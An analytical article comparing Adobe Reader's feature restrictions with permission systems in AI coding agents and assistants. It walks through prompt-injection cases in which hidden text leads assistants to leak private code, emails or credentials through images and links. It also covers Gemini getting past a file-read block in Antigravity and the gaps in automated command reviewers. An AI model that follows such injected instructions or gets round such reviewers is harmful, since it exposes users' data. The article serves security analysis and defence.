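Adobe already had a denylist before 2010. Its *Windows Registry Reference*, a guide to settings for administrators, dates the list of permitted and prohibited attachments to version 7.0, two major versions earlier. Adobe seems to have already been checking attachments against such a list when it began to check launch actions too in June 2010. That would explain why Stevens had to use the launch action, which Adobe did not yet check.

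The arrangement has changed very little. The table of prohibited file types in Adobe's *Acrobat 9 Family of Products Security Feature User Guide* starts with the same eight entries as the current one. According to the manual, Adobe left the checkbox on by default so that common file types would open easily, and today's guide gives the same reason in nearly the same words.

Adobe's current guide, *Attachments*, lists about 90 prohibited file types and says that the list is incomplete and still growing. It includes programs, scripts, Windows shortcuts and compressed archives such as ZIP files, as well as 17 types belonging to Microsoft's Access database. Word documents are not on the list, and Adobe uses them as its example of a file that should open easily. They were also the most common type in F-Secure's collection of malicious files from 2008. The denylist stops a PDF from starting a program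 directly, but a PDF can still lead its reader to a second document that opens in another program with its own dangerous features.

For a file type on neither list, Reader asks the user, who can open the file once, always allow that type or never allow it. Adobe's *Attachments as security risks in Acrobat and Acrobat Reader* explains how to restore the original lists and notes that this sometimes gives the best security. Restoring them helps because the user's own list of allowed types grows over time. Someone who chooses "always allow" to open one file also permits that type in every later document, including those from strangers.

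The misunderstanding of 2010 also persists in Adobe's own documentation. Near the top of *Attachments*, Adobe advises readers to prevent attachments from launching applications and adds that this is the default. Further down, it says that opening attachments in other applications is on by default. The two statements are consistent only if the first is about prohibited file types, and an administrator who reads only the first would think Reader was stricter than it is.

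Administrators can change all of this and stop users from changing it back. Adobe's *File attachments* and the registry guide offer them several choices:

- They can block every attachment except PDF and FDF files (FDF is a format for form data), as US defence settings require according to STIG Viewer's *Adobe Reader DC must prevent opening files other than PDF or FDF* (2021).
- They can allow or prohibit a single file type, or have Reader ask about it. A company that needs its staff to open ZIP files from PDFs can permit those and leave programs blocked.
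- They can decide what happens to types on neither list. If they choose to block these, the denylist becomes an allowlist, because Reader then opens only what someone has approved.
- They can allow everything, which brings back the risk that Adobe reduced in 2010.

The third choice, a single setting, is probably the most useful. Adobe sets it to "ask" by default, so the user decides whether to open an unfamiliar type of file.

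### Removing part of a feature

Adobe was trying to separate the launches customers wanted from those attackers wanted, and file type is a sensible way to do it. Few businesses need a PDF to start a program attached to it, but many might want a report to open its accompanying spreadsheet. Blocking only attached programs should disrupt legitimate users much less than blocking all launches.

With the checkbox cleared, Reader opens no outside files, so it doesn't need to judge whether a file is dangerous. A denylist requires it to recognise every prohibited file, and one mistake is enough to let a program through. A researcher found such a mistake in one day. Partial removal therefore brings back some of the work of patching, because the vendor must find and fix errors in the filter.

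Arguably, Adobe should have cleared the checkbox for everyone and let businesses turn it back on. Home users, who were the targets of the Royal Mail emails, would mostly not have noticed. Gottwals was already telling organisations to re-enable what they needed, so Adobe evidently believed some of them could do it. On this view, Adobe left everyone exposed for the convenience of customers who had IT departments to help them.

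Arkin's statement doesn't include a good reply to this. The June update fixed 16 other vulnerabilities, and attackers were already exploiting one of them. If companies had expected the update to break their documents, some would have put off installing it and remained open to attacks that needed no click. Stopping the launch action completely could have left those companies less safe overall. Adobe might have avoided this problem by announcing the change earlier or releasing it separately from the urgent fixes.

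The denylist was a reasonable compromise mainly because Adobe also fixed the warning dialog. If the old dialog had stayed, an attacker using the Bkis bypass could still have written the warning's text. After the fix, the user saw a truthful question instead. That is still weak protection for a person who believes a parcel is waiting, and Adobe could have strengthened it by making refusal the only option for any file type it didn't recognise.

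Adobe's problem was also fairly small, because file types have names, new ones appear slowly, and engineers can correct the code that recognises them. Nobody can list all the instructions that might reach a model, which is why David C advises against denylists for language models.

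## How AI coding agents restrict the commands they run

Most people never need a PDF to start another program, so Adobe could restrict the launch action without making Reader much worse at its main job. But a coding agent starts programs all the time by issuing commands, which are lines of text that tell the computer what program to run and what to run it on. The agent uses commands to install the libraries a project depends on, build the software, run its tests and put the result on a server.

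A coding agent can do a lot with commands alone. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding agents. Two were full products with separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, while the third, mini-SWE-agent, had only a command line. No agent was consistently better than the others at repairing faults in real software.

The same researchers also tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code without the command line. It repaired 34 of 45 hard faults, compared with 35 or 36 when it could run commands. This loss is surprisingly small and suggests that an agent can still be useful without commands. But this was one run with one strong model, and the benchmark's tests checked the repairs afterwards. A developer whose agent can't run commands has to do that checking, and the agent can't deploy a website or update a database at all. A vendor could offer a mode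 without commands for jobs like repairs, but removing commands for everyone would remove much of what the product can do.

Vendors have instead tried to allow useful commands and block harmful ones, as Adobe did with file types. This is harder with commands, because their text often doesn't show what they will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes a project's old build files. Each project defines what the command deletes, so the same command can remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

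### Asking about every command

The simplest design lets the user decide. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and proceeds if the user approves.

Developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often in the middle of a project, and approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%.

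A high approval rate for commands doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are quite willing to say no when asked about the direction of the work.

Many users also stop the agent from asking for permission. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Similarly, Reader users in 2010 could tell the program not to warn them again.

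Vendors have sometimes encouraged users to let agents run commands without approval. Cursor, a code editor built around an AI agent, became Grok Build at the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). If someone using its command-line version turns on automatic running three times in a row, the program suggests leaving it on "to help avoid endless approval loops", according to Cursor. In *Run mode not respected*, a user complains that the editor's approval prompt included a pre-ticked box that switched on a more automatic mode.

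Cursor later deprecated its own version of this design, the "Ask Every Time" mode, in version 3.5 on 22 May 2026. New users can no longer choose it, but they can get the same behaviour by choosing an allowlist and leaving it empty.

### The denylist that Cursor withdrew

A denylist of dangerous commands interrupts work much less, because the agent runs everything else without asking. Cursor's optional auto-run feature worked this way until July 2025, when researchers at the security company Backslash reported four ways for a hijacked agent to run commands on the list. Information Security Buzz reports that Cursor first blamed users for not writing more careful lists. The researchers answered that no list could be complete, because every blocked command has unlimited equivalents.

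Cursor then replaced the denylist with allowlists for auto-run in version 1.3, according to Venom in *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls*. Check Point Research dates that version to 29 July 2025, a week after the press report. In 2010, by contrast, Adobe repaired its denylist after the bypass and kept it.

Both decisions make sense. Adobe's list only has to cover file types, but nobody can write a comparable list of commands. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 denylists that developers had published with their projects, and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% did not fully block the operations they targeted. Completing a list would take 217 more commands on average. Developers leave some gaps because they don't know the lesser-known commands, and others on purpose because the commands also have harmless uses. They face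 the same problem as Arkin, who didn't want to break his customers' documents.

Unlike a PDF, an agent can also try another method when it is blocked. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration against Antigravity, Google's coding tool, in which a web page contained hidden instructions to collect the user's credentials. Antigravity blocked its model, Gemini, from opening the file that held them, but Gemini found another way to read it. The attacker only had to state the goal, not how to get past the restriction.

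Some users still want a denylist. In *Huge fan of "allowlist" terminal (NOT sandbox!)*, one user asks Cursor to add one alongside the allowlist because they can't wait around to approve every harmless command. The request is reasonable if the worry is accidents, since a short denylist will stop many of an agent's ordinary mistakes, even though a determined attacker will get past it.

### What an allowlist permits

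With an allowlist, nobody needs to predict every harmful command, but the agent has to ask the user about anything unlisted, so it asks often until the list has grown. Each addition prevents future interruptions but slightly reduces protection. The broad rules that Claude Code users write show how much protection can be lost, because a list that permits a general-purpose programming language permits almost anything someone can write in it.

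Cursor's allowlist also had a flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that in versions before 1.3 an attacker could use prompt injection to run unlisted commands without the user's approval. Version 1.3, which dropped the denylist in favor of the allowlist, fixed the flaw.

In both cases the agent ran something it should not have, so the failures looked alike to a user. The allowlist flaw was an ordinary vulnerability in the code that compared commands with the list, and Cursor could patch it. Better code could also have closed some of the gaps in the denylist, but the denylist would still have permitted every harmful command that the user had not thought of.

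Cursor later began running commands in a sandbox, where they needed no approval even if they were not on the allowlist. In *Dangerous change in last update!*, a user describes an agent that saved changes to the project's history with a command the user had deliberately left off the allowlist. The user found no setting between having Cursor ask about every command and letting it run unlisted ones.

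Another user, who had opened the whole disk as the agent's workspace, complained that the list blocked nothing. The reply in *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous* was that the sandbox confines the agent to its workspace, so the sandbox restricts little when the workspace is the entire disk. That is true, but anyone who saw "Command Allowlist" in the settings could reasonably have expected it to limit which commands ran.

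### Letting a second model decide

Both products now start with an automated reviewer, a second AI model that looks at a proposed action and decides whether it may go ahead. Cursor introduced its version, Auto-review, as the recommended default in 3.6, on 29 May 2026. Cursor's *Run Modes* explains the order of the checks:

1. If a call is on the allowlist, it runs immediately.
2. If it is a command that can work within the sandbox's limits, it runs there.
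3. Anything else goes to the reviewer, a small model that can read files on the user's computer, such as a script that the command would run.
4. If the reviewer blocks the call, the agent can try another approach, or it can insist, in which case Cursor asks the user.

Users can also give the reviewer instructions in plain English, for example to ask before any command that affects a particular cloud service. Cursor's announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, calls the feature "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and recommends the allowlist to anyone who wants strict control. Within a month, Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) recorded that the documentation had changed to describe allowlists as best-effort too.

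Claude Code restricts commands through auto mode. Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that every plan starts in it from version 2.1.283. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. It sends most other actions, including commands, to a reviewer unless a narrow rule already permits them. It ignores very broad rules that users wrote to avoid being asked for approval, because those rules would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

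The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something, and removes the results of earlier tool calls because they might contain an attacker's text. A fast first check answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the reviewer considers the action again, reasoning step by step. The agent receives the reason for any refusal and usually finds another way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

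The second check greatly reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's early tests, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. The share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, though the 17% figure comes from just 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

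Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions in the study's 128 scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, partly because many of those actions were edits to project files, which the reviewer never sees. The scenarios were designed to be hard, so the 81% figure does not estimate the miss rate in normal use, but it does show that Auto mode's performance depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what the agent may do.

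### When the command looks harmless

Wu and colleagues tested a different weakness by giving agents 682 tasks in which an obvious way of doing the job causes harm, and another 102 in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They paired each of these 102 tasks with a harmless one that had the same request and command.

Caper's developers compared it with existing reviewers. Caper first runs a command in a sandbox without network access and records which files changed and what connections the command attempted. A model then decides whether those effects fit the user's request. If they don't, Caper restores the earlier state.

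| What approves the commands | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 hidden-tool tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper, in the researchers' own agent | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

These figures don't fairly measure Anthropic's product, because the tests used an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. The comparison between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code is still informative, since both used the same two models. In the hidden-tool tasks, showing the reviewer what the command did cut harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

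Stricter judgement would not have achieved this. When Caper's reviewer had the whole conversation but no record of the effects, it prevented much of the harm but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. It could not tell the harmful cases from their harmless twins, and neither could a person reading the same command in an approval prompt.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's August article also directly compares people with auto mode. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through an unnamed research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

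Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

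Anthropic's numbers also show that a person would have added little to the automated reviewer. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers refused only six of them, so 110 would still have run if every command had needed approval from both.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to explain a change it had already decided to make, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, and someone who approves a command in a practice environment might well look harder if it could delete a year of their work. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

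The comparison is also limited because it counts only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a false alarm rate. Anthropic's earlier figure of 0.4% suggests that this rate is low, but it comes from the company's own employees and a version of the reviewer that was several months older.

The article also compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes, so the manual sessions may have included more dangerous work.

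When the article came out, Willison accepted its main finding, writing that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't make them behave safely. But he pointed to the 11% that auto mode missed, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He doubted that any version of auto mode could protect a user whose project told the agent to run a malicious third-party package. The hidden-tool tasks, which Wu and colleagues published two months later, suggest that he was right to worry, as does wunderwuzzi's attack on auto mode.

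### Can a warning take the place of removal?

The Claude Code test weakens Adobe's first defense of the launch action, that the warning was strong enough. In the test, 86% of the professional testers approved even though the prompts were truthful and the danger was visible. Adobe was right to correct its dialog, but the test suggests that even an accurate warning can fail most of the time.

The 13.6% doesn't apply directly to Reader, though, because most people rarely saw a launch warning, whereas the testers met the dangerous prompt among many routine ones. Even the 17% from early in a session comes from people already used to approving. A warning that appears once a year may well work better, and users reject 39% of plans, so they do stop and think about some questions. Nobody seems to have measured how many people who opened the fake Royal Mail invoice approved the launch.

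A coding agent that asks for approval of every command produces far too many warnings. An approval prompt is probably most useful for a few serious actions that the user can understand, such as publishing code or deleting data from a live service. Cursor has separate protections that can require approval before the agent deletes files or changes anything outside the workspace, even when other settings would let the action run.

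An automated reviewer isn't subject to fatigue, but it leaves the capability in place and depends on detecting each abuse. Anthropic instructs its reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Reader 9.3.3 treated prohibited file types similarly, and Anthropic's rule has the same weakness, because it only helps when the reviewer detects what the command is doing.

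The August results led Willison to look for a more drastic solution, a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The agents could still run commands, and a mistaken approval would do the user much less harm.

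## Turning a feature off for everyone

In 2010 Adobe refused to switch off the launch action because some customers relied on it. But version 9.5.1 of Reader and Acrobat, released on 10 April 2012, turned off 3D content by default and no longer included its own copy of Flash.

### 3D content and the bundled copy of Flash

A PDF can contain a 3D model, such as a machine part that the user can rotate on screen. In December 2011 attackers were exploiting an error in the code that displayed these models. Adobe knew of limited, targeted attacks on version 9 for Windows. As a stopgap, CERT/CC, the clearing house that had confirmed Foxit's fix in 2010, suggested deleting or blocking the file that handled one 3D format, which would leave models in another format working.

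Adobe patched the error, and four months later it turned 3D off by default. David Lenoe, who managed Adobe's security response team, said the feature was not commonly used and attackers could exploit it in certain circumstances, according to TechCentral.ie's *Adobe Reader vulnerabilities patched, bundled Flash Player removed*. CISA's *Adobe Reader and Acrobat Security Updates and Architectural Improvements* (2012), a US government alert, attributes the change to the 3D code's history of vulnerabilities. Carsten Eiram of Secunia, a company that tracked software flaws, had long been telling users to disable 3D.

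The change seems to have applied only to version 9. Adobe's table of settings lists the 3D switch under 9.5.1 and notes that version 10 did not have it. Version 10 had the sandbox, which Adobe had said would stop the December attack, so the company may have thought the switch unnecessary there.

Adobe removed Flash from Reader for a different reason. The bundled copy often lacked the latest patches, as in June 2010, because Adobe normally updated Reader only once a quarter. Version 10.1.3, released alongside 9.5.1, contained three Flash updates that Adobe had already released separately. Starting with 9.5.1, version 9 used the Flash plug-in that the user had installed for a browser, so a single update protected both. Adobe also dropped the quarterly schedule, which Eiram said had "never worked for Adobe". Version 10 kept its bundled copy for the time being because Adobe was still working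 on the code to run without it.

Users who had only Internet Explorer or Chrome lost Flash in their PDFs unless they installed another version of Flash, because Reader could not use the one made for Internet Explorer or the one built into Chrome. Removing the duplicate copy shortened the time that users spent with an outdated version, but it left the capability in place for everyone else, and a malicious PDF could still exploit an error in Flash. Eiram thought Adobe should turn Flash off by default too, because most users did not need it in PDFs.

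Turning off 3D did more for security because it protected users from every error in the 3D code, including those nobody had found. Adobe could do this with little disruption because few people used the feature, and an engineer who needed 3D models could switch it back on.

### Why JavaScript stayed on

The alert that announced the 3D change also advised users to turn off JavaScript, which Adobe had left on. Turning off JavaScript had also been the interim workaround for an earlier critical vulnerability. Adobe warned of that vulnerability on 19 February 2009, when attackers were already using it, and a patch was not due until 11 March. Four days after the warning, Qualys' *Should JavaScript be Disabled in Adobe Acrobat by Default?* (2009) raised the question in its title.

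JavaScript was probably the more dangerous of the two features, because a script can do far more than a 3D model. But many forms relied on JavaScript, and companies would have noticed at once if their forms stopped calculating. Adobe seems to have considered how many people used a feature at least as much as how dangerous it was.

Adobe built a way to block individual JavaScript functions instead of turning JavaScript off. (A function here is an operation in Reader that a script can trigger, such as showing a message.) In 2009, Adobe added a denylist of functions, named the JavaScript Blacklist Framework, in versions 9.2 and 8.1.7.

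On Windows, Reader blocks any function that is on either of two lists, one for a company's administrators and one for Adobe. When Adobe learns that a function is vulnerable, it can add the function to its list through an update. This removes the capability until another update repairs the function and takes it off the list.

Stevens (2010), in *Adobe Reader JavaScript Blacklist Framework*, tested the framework in January 2010. A script ran normally until it reached the blocked function, and then Reader cancelled the script and warned the user. Simple ways of disguising the function's name did not get past the check, but the list could only hold functions that Adobe had added to JavaScript. Stevens tried and failed to block a function built into the language that malicious PDFs often used. He recommended the framework only to people who could not turn JavaScript off, and only for vulnerabilities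 that had no patch yet.

If a document contains a blocked function, Reader also blocks all the document's other scripts. This makes sense for a malicious document, but a legitimate form could lose all its calculations because of one line of code.

Niall O'Donovan, a form developer, thought the framework had broken one of his forms. A client used the form to send text messages to many phones at once, and in February 2010 it stopped working. O'Donovan described the problem in the comments on Cameron's *Acrobat/Reader 9.3 Now Available* (2010), a post on a blog about PDF forms. A yellow warning bar appeared, and clicking to trust the form did not help. Digitally signing the form removed the bar, but the script still failed.

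His later tests suggest a different cause. The form worked in Acrobat on Windows and failed only on the Mac, and he could not find a list of blocked functions on either computer. The script was also written in FormCalc, another language for forms, rather than JavaScript. Stefan Cameron, who wrote the blog, suspected a bug, and O'Donovan reported one to Adobe. This is weak evidence that the framework broke forms, but better evidence that a new restriction can be hard to diagnose. Three weeks later O'Donovan, by then working full time on a different development platform, still didn't know what was blocking the script.

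### The JavaScript attack of 2025 and 2026

In 2026, Malwarebytes described a malicious PDF that read a victim's files and sent them to an attacker. The attack depended on JavaScript and exploited CVE-2026-34621, an error that let a script in an ordinary document use Reader's most powerful functions, which are normally unavailable to such scripts.

Haifei Li found the attack through EXPMON, his public service for testing suspicious files, after someone submitted a sample on 26 March 2026. On 7 April, EXPMON (2026) reported that the attack worked on the latest version of Reader and that the victim only had to open the file. Li changed the sample to contact his own server, then used it to steal a picture from his test computer and run code that the server sent back. He never received the further attack code that the real attackers' server was apparently meant to deliver.

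A second sample had been on VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many antivirus programs, since 28 November 2025. Help Net Security's *Adobe issues emergency fix for Acrobat Reader flaw exploited in the wild* reported that both samples contained Russian text about gas supply disruption. Sophos' *Adobe Reader zero-day vulnerability in active exploitation* (2026) took the Russian-language lures as a sign that the attackers had chosen their victims. Adobe (2026) released a patch on 11 April, more than four months after the November sample appeared.

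Turning JavaScript off would almost certainly have stopped this attack, because a script that started when the document opened did everything Li observed, from collecting information to fetching more code. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32093*, an entry in a vulnerability database, recommends turning JavaScript off because this disables the "primary attack vector". The Stack's *Adobe Reader 0day abused in wild to deliver three-stage exploit chain* and the law firm Mishcon de Reya also suggested it as a temporary defense.

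The victim could still have undone this protection. When JavaScript is off and a document tries to use it, Reader can show a yellow bar that lets the user trust the document once or always. Someone expecting a file about gas supplies might well have chosen to trust it. Since version 10.1.2, administrators have been able to turn JavaScript off and lock the setting. The attackers could also have tried a different exploit, since the security specialist Zeltser points out that some PDF exploits work without JavaScript.

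The denylist of functions would have been much less useful, because defenders did not know which functions to block until Li published his analysis, more than four months after the attack began.

On 14 April, three days after the emergency patch, Adobe (2026) fixed two more vulnerabilities of the same type. It knew of no attacks that used them. Errors of this type occur in JavaScript, so turning JavaScript off probably protected users from all three vulnerabilities, including the two that the first patch had not fixed.

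There is a good case for turning JavaScript off by default and letting users enable it for each document. The test of approval prompts in Claude Code suggests that many people would enable it without much thought. Still, an attack that now runs as soon as the file opens would need a click, and people who only read PDFs would rarely be asked. The change would cause the most trouble for organisations that send forms to the public, because they can't change the settings on their customers' computers.

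### Images in GitHub Copilot Chat

AI vendors have also turned features off for everyone. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has an assistant called Copilot Chat that answers questions about a user's projects, including private ones. Its answers could contain images, which a browser fetches automatically, and the request can carry private data to whoever runs the image's server. An attacker who injected a prompt might therefore receive the data as soon as the answer appeared.

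By June 2024 Willison had listed five other products with this weakness, including ChatGPT and Google Bard. At that time, GitHub fixed Copilot Chat in the VS Code editor by blocking images from untrusted sites.

A year later a researcher at Legit Security got private code out of Copilot Chat on GitHub's website by putting instructions in a hidden comment on a proposed code change. The site also restricted where images could come from, but it allowed GitHub's own image server, and the data left through that server. GitHub responded by disabling images in Copilot Chat completely, according to Legit Security's *CamoLeak*. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* dates the change to 14 August 2025 and adds that GitHub blocked this use of the image server.

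Unlike Adobe, which used a denylist in 2010, GitHub stopped trying to filter images and turned them off. As long as images stay off, an attacker can't use them to steal data from a chat, no matter how easily the model is tricked.

Both of GitHub's measures dealt with images, so the model could presumably still be tricked. In Legit Security's tests, hidden comments had also made Copilot Chat recommend a malicious software package to another user and show a link that would leak private code if the user clicked it.

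### Links in Microsoft 365 Copilot's diagrams

In August 2025 Adam Logue, a security researcher, reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. When a user asked Copilot to summarize a spreadsheet containing hidden instructions, it looked up recent emails and drew a diagram that resembled a login button. If the user clicked it, the contents of the emails went to the attacker. By September Microsoft had removed clickable links from Copilot's diagrams, according to Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025).

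Microsoft had fixed another leak in the same product a few months earlier. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack that the security company Aim Labs had reported in January. That attack also put private data into a web address.

Another leak was found in May 2026, this time in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that could email the user's own inbox without approval. Willison (2026) explains in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that these messages could contain images from outside websites, so opening one could give an attacker access to the user's files. Microsoft may not have required approval because a message to oneself seems harmless.

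Prompt injection also remained possible. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, disclosed that hidden text in a Word document could make Copilot change the figures in a document it was drafting. Copilot also copied the hidden text into the new document, where it could affect the next document. The attack still worked 144 days after Måløy first reported it to Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* reports that Microsoft tried two mitigations in that time, including a newer model.

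### Local commands in Comet

Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can carry out tasks on web pages. Browsers normally prevent extensions (small add-on programs) from running commands on the user's computer, but Comet had an interface that let them do so. The interface was based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI products to other software. According to TestingCatalog, local MCP connections would let the assistant manage desktop programs and files.

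SquareX, a browser security company, argues in *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* that extensions built into Perplexity's Comet browser could run any command without the user's explicit permission. An attacker would first have to take over one of those extensions or Perplexity's website. For its demonstration, SquareX manually installed a fake extension that then ran ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment. SiliconANGLE reported the warning on 19 November 2025 in *SquareX warns hidden API in Perplexity’s Comet browser enables full device takeover*.

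Perplexity denied that users were at risk without their consent, and TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"* quotes the company's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, calling SquareX's claim about consent "categorically false". Dwyer said that users set up local connections themselves and specify the command to run, and that any further command needs their confirmation. He also said that repeating the attack would require turning on developer mode and installing malware by hand. SquareX replied that its researchers never saw a request for permission and that three outside researchers had reproduced the attack.

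Both sides could be right. Perplexity was describing a user who adds a connection in the normal way, while in SquareX's demonstration an extension used the interface directly, which might not trigger the same consent screen. Perplexity's point about manual installation is a fair criticism of the demonstration, but it is less convincing as a defense of the interface, because an attacker who found a suitable flaw in a built-in extension would not need to install anything.

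Perplexity changed the browser anyway. It told SecurityWeek that it had acted out of an abundance of caution, according to *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. After an unannounced update, SquareX's demonstration produced only the message "Local MCP is not enabled". The wording suggests that Perplexity disabled the interface rather than deleting it.

This change did nothing to prevent prompt injection, because SquareX's attack did not involve it. MIT AI Agent Index's *Comet* records that Brave, which makes a competing browser, had separately found prompt injection in Comet. Closing the interface may still limit the damage if someone tricks the assistant, because one of the extensions that could use the interface also carries out the assistant's actions.

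### What users lost

None of the three removals seems to have hurt users much. MintMCP, a software vendor, called GitHub's fix "blunt" because it took away a useful feature, but answers about code are mostly text. Microsoft's users can still ask for a diagram and get the links separately. Comet's users may have lost the most, since the interface would have let the assistant work outside the browser. But the interface was new and Perplexity had barely documented it, so not many people can have depended on it.

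GitHub does not seem to have brought images back into Copilot Chat's answers. GitHub's *Copilot vision is generally available* (2026) announces a different feature, which lets users attach images to their questions. An attached image could contain hidden instructions, but it doesn't give an attacker a way to get data out.

Microsoft has not announced the return of links in diagrams either, but in July 2026 Copilot began showing images from users' files and meetings in its answers, according to Collab365's *Microsoft Copilot now shows images from your files and meetings* (2026). This is much safer than showing images from any website if Copilot fetches them only from Microsoft's own storage. It may still be risky, because GitHub's image server had also looked like a safe source.

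It is unclear whether Perplexity has restored local commands. The MIT index lists MCP support among Comet's features without distinguishing local connections from remote ones.

### Removing a route and removing the effect

Turning off 3D in Reader removed one way for an attacker to run code on a victim's computer but left JavaScript as another. GitHub likewise closed one route by which private data could leave Copilot Chat. An attacker needs only one working route, so data exfiltration remains possible until the vendor closes them all.

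Closing all the routes is difficult because they are ordinary features. Links, images, emails and web searches all contact other computers, and they become dangerous when combined with Willison's other two ingredients, private data and text from strangers. A vendor can therefore open a new route by adding a convenient feature, as Microsoft did when it let Cowork email the user.

To remove the effect itself, a vendor would have to take away one of Willison's three ingredients completely. An assistant that couldn't contact unapproved addresses by any means would come much closer to this than one that merely can't show images. It would also be less useful, because it couldn't look up a page that nobody had approved.

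Closing one route can still be worthwhile, especially if it is the easiest to use. An image can leak data without any action by the user, while a link needs a click. Logue's attack needed the fake login button to get that click, and Logue compared it with an earlier attack on Cursor that used images and needed no click. Without images, an attacker has to fool both the model and the user, which fits Arkin's argument that vendors should make attacks more expensive.

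Måløy's attack is a harder case, because it damages the user's own document and doesn't need to send any data out. Copilot alters the figures using its ordinary ability to write, which is the main reason people use it in Word. Microsoft can't remove that ability and keep the product, so it has to make the model harder to trick or get users to check the figures.

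## Sandboxes and optional restricted modes

When a vendor can't remove a feature without ruining the product, it can still limit what the feature can access. Adobe did this in November 2010, when it added a sandbox called Protected Mode to Reader 10 on Windows. Reader kept JavaScript, 3D models and attachments, but it now processed PDFs inside the sandbox, with very few rights on the computer.

### How Reader's sandbox works

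Protected Mode splits Reader into two processes, or running programs, with separate permissions. One opens the PDF, draws its pages and runs its scripts, but can do very little outside the sandbox. To save a file, for example, it sends a request to the second, trusted process, called the broker. The broker checks the request against a set of rules and either performs the action or refuses. Dark Reading's *Upcoming security feature for Adobe Reader puts PDFs in protected mode* explains that requests to open attachments in other programs also go through the broker.

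The sandbox confines an attacker to the same process whether the error they exploit is in the 3D code, the JavaScript code or any other feature. Brad Arkin said in IT Pro's *Q&A* that an attacker who took over Reader "will get stuck inside the sandbox".

The first version of Adobe Reader's sandbox restricted only writing, according to eWeek's *Adobe Reader X Sandboxing Security Technology Arrives*. An expert in Help Net Security's *Q&A* pointed out that malicious code could therefore stay inside the sandbox, read the user's files and send them to an attacker. Version 11 of Reader added limits on reading, according to Dark Reading's *Adobe builds on its sandboxing protections*.

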